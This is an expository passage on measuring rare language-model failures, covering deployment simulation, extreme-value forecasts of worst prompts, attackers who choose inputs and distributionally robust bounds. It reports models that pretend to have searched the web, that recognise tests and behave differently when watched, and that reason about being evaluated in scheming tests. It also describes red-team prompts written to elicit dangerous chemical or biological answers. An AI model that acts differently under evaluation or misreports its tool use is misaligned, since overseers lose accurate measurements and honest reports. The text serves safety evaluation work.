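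Some of the rewrites also soften the request. In one original, a customer wants to dispute a card payment to trick a shop into giving a refund, and the rewrite leaves out the trick. So changes in meaning may explain a small part of the effect. Even so, a tester who wants the failure rate for a type of request has to assume a distribution over wordings, and the estimate may depend heavily on that assumption.

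### Replaying real conversations

A tester can avoid guessing P0 by recording it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does this before releasing a model. The method, called Deployment Simulation, has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model.
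2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Have a language model grade the answers for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and false claims about what a tool had returned. For comparison, they used one of OpenAI's standard tests, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

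The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the standard test. The 13 cases come from three model releases and include only disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the standard test's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist content from either model. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the standard test 16 times.

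The simulation had a harder time beating the assumption that a new model misbehaves exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

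OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post about the same work, puts the median error at a factor of 1.5. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

To check whether the older conversations had caused such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. They concluded that if the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the change in conversations would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. They suspect that a software mismatch, which they have since fixed, caused most of these.

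Even much older conversations were somewhat useful. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, when it ran on earlier models. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent conversations.

This is good evidence that past conversations can represent future ones when the failures are fairly common and the models are similar. Most of the rates were between one and a few hundred per 100,000 answers, and the models came out only months apart. The evidence is weaker for much rarer failures, whose rates are more sensitive to P0, and for models with new abilities that attract new kinds of requests.

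### Rare failures and recognisable tests

Deployment Simulation is plain Monte Carlo with a more realistic P0, so it still needs very many runs to measure rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as importance sampling does. But this approach can't reveal failures that depend on requests nobody has made yet.

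Real conversations also help because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 uses, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of test cases and mistakes no real uses for tests, the measured failure rate is one in 100,000, a hundred times too low. If it recognises every test case, the measured rate is zero. Importance weights can't correct that zero, because the proposal never produces the situations in which the model fails. This violates the support condition, however varied the tests are.

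Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model can therefore recognise traditional tests when asked, but it may not think about this while answering. Its written reasoning gives more direct evidence that it sometimes does. In a set of tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions), 26.8% of the transcripts contained explicit reasoning about being evaluated, compared with 0.018% for real conversations.

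Realism is harder to achieve with agents, because a test case includes the files, websites and other systems the agent uses. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They then asked a model to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, once the imitator could consult the original session, the code and records of earlier tool responses.

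### Forecasting the worst prompt

A tester can learn more from the same number of prompts by estimating a failure probability for each one, as in the previous section, instead of recording only whether it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such estimates to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be among many more prompts than they test. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method works as follows:

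1. Estimate the failure probability pᵢ of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ), which increases with pᵢ and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S to 1/n. This gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting back gives p(n) = exp(−e^(−ψ(n))).

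On such a line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p(n) by the same factor. Suppose the line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The exponent goes from −6 to −4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. The line then gives a probability of 10^(−2.67), or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

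The straight line relies on a theorem that, under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent draws approaches one of three types. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that falls off exponentially, so the logarithm of S is a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect their scores to follow this type, by analogy with how language models improve with more training, but they don't prove it. Even if they are right, the line may hold only over a limited range. The distribution of the largest draw from a bell curve also approaches the Gumbel type, but the logarithm of the bell curve's tail keeps bending downwards, so a straight line extended far enough would overestimate how bad the worst prompt is.

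Jones and colleagues tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts designed to elicit the answer. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the tested model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which stood in for harmful answers generally. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

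The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the scores were off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

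A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term, which is a measure closer to real harm. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would produce the term in more than half of its answers.

Angell and colleagues make a similar forecast without fitting a line. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above τ is

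1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of prompts exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 rewrites, and the resulting forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewrites of the same request in both groups.

The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the worst prompt already tested. If none of 2,300 independent test prompts exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. But by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of prompts could still exceed τ. If 0.13% did, there would be a 73% chance of finding at least one among 1,000 new prompts.

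Both methods assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens if the distribution changes, and they point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

### When an attacker chooses the input

If an attacker knows an input that makes a system fail and can use it at will, the input's probability under P0 doesn't matter. In the two-corner example, random inputs cause a failure about once in 274,000 runs, but someone who controls both variables can choose (3, 3) and cause a failure every time. The right quantity is then the worst case the attacker can reach.

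Someone attacking a language model can usually choose the prompt but not the random choice of words in the answer, so the relevant number is the highest failure probability of any prompt they can find. For the request about xenophobic attitudes, this probability is at least 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, based on the estimate for the worst rewrite. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and ten attempts with that rewrite would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

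A tester has to search for such prompts. Jones and colleagues object that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and that it can miss others by looking at the wrong kind of input or stopping at a local optimum. If an attacker is choosing the inputs, the first objection matters much less, but the second matters more because the attacker may be better at searching than the tester.

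The worst case can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a model fails only if the prompt contains a particular random 256-bit password. If the model's outputs don't reveal how close a guess is, nobody could find the password by trial and error, so the failure matters only if someone knows or can steal the password. A tester therefore has to decide what the attacker knows and how many attempts they can make.

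Most public systems have both ordinary users and attackers. If attackers send one message in 100,000 and succeed a tenth of the time, they cause one failure per million messages. That would double the failure rate of a system that fails ordinary users once per million messages. Recorded conversations may include past attacks, but those were aimed at an older model.

### The worst plausible distribution

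A tester who isn't sure about P0 can choose a set U of plausible distributions and report the highest failure probability under any of them:

p_max = max over P in U of P(f(X) ≤ γ)

This approach is called distributional robustness. If U contains only P0, p_max is the ordinary failure probability. If U contains every possible distribution, p_max is 1 if any failure exists, which is no more informative than a search for the worst case. The useful sets lie in between. Suppose failure means that x is 4 or more, and the tester knows only that x is normally distributed with a mean between −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.2. Then p_max is about 0.18%, which is 56 times the failure probability under the standard normal distribution.

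The tester can consider more distributions without running the system more often by reusing the same draws from a proposal q and weighting each failure by P(x)/q(x) for each distribution P in the set. In the example, the 450 draws from the proposal centred at 4 are also enough for a nominal distribution centred at 0.5, which needs about 390 for a relative error of 10%. But the proposal has to cover the failures that matter under every distribution in the set.

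Past variation can help the tester choose the set. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. A developer could make a separate forecast from each week's conversations and report the highest.

Another option is to include every distribution within a certain divergence of P0. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, do this with Rényi divergences. In a common definition, the divergence of order α is

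D_α = ln(average of (P(x)/P0(x))^α over draws from P0)/(α − 1)

A higher order puts more emphasis on places where P is much larger than P0. As α approaches 1, D_α becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The order makes a great difference for rare failures. Suppose P0 is standard normal and failure means exceeding a threshold with probability one in a million. For each order, let the set be just large enough to include a bell curve whose centre has moved by 0.045. That small shift raises the failure probability by only about 25%, but the sets also contain much worse distributions:

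| Order of the divergence | Highest failure probability in the set |
|---|---|
| 1 (Kullback–Leibler) | about 230 in a million |
| 2 | 46 in a million |
| 10 | 3.1 in a million |

The Kullback–Leibler set is so pessimistic because it includes distributions that make every failure 230 times as likely while hardly changing anything else. Limiting the divergence of order 10 instead excludes such distributions, but it also excludes some realistic ones. For example, a bell curve with a standard deviation 6% larger than assumed has an infinite divergence of order 10, so any finite limit excludes it.

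Birrell and colleagues let the user specify what kind of change in the tail to allow. They then build a set of distributions around that choice and derive bounds that hold for every distribution in the set. One of their applications is a model of lithium-ion battery failure. The user still has to judge which changes are plausible, often with very few observations from the tail.
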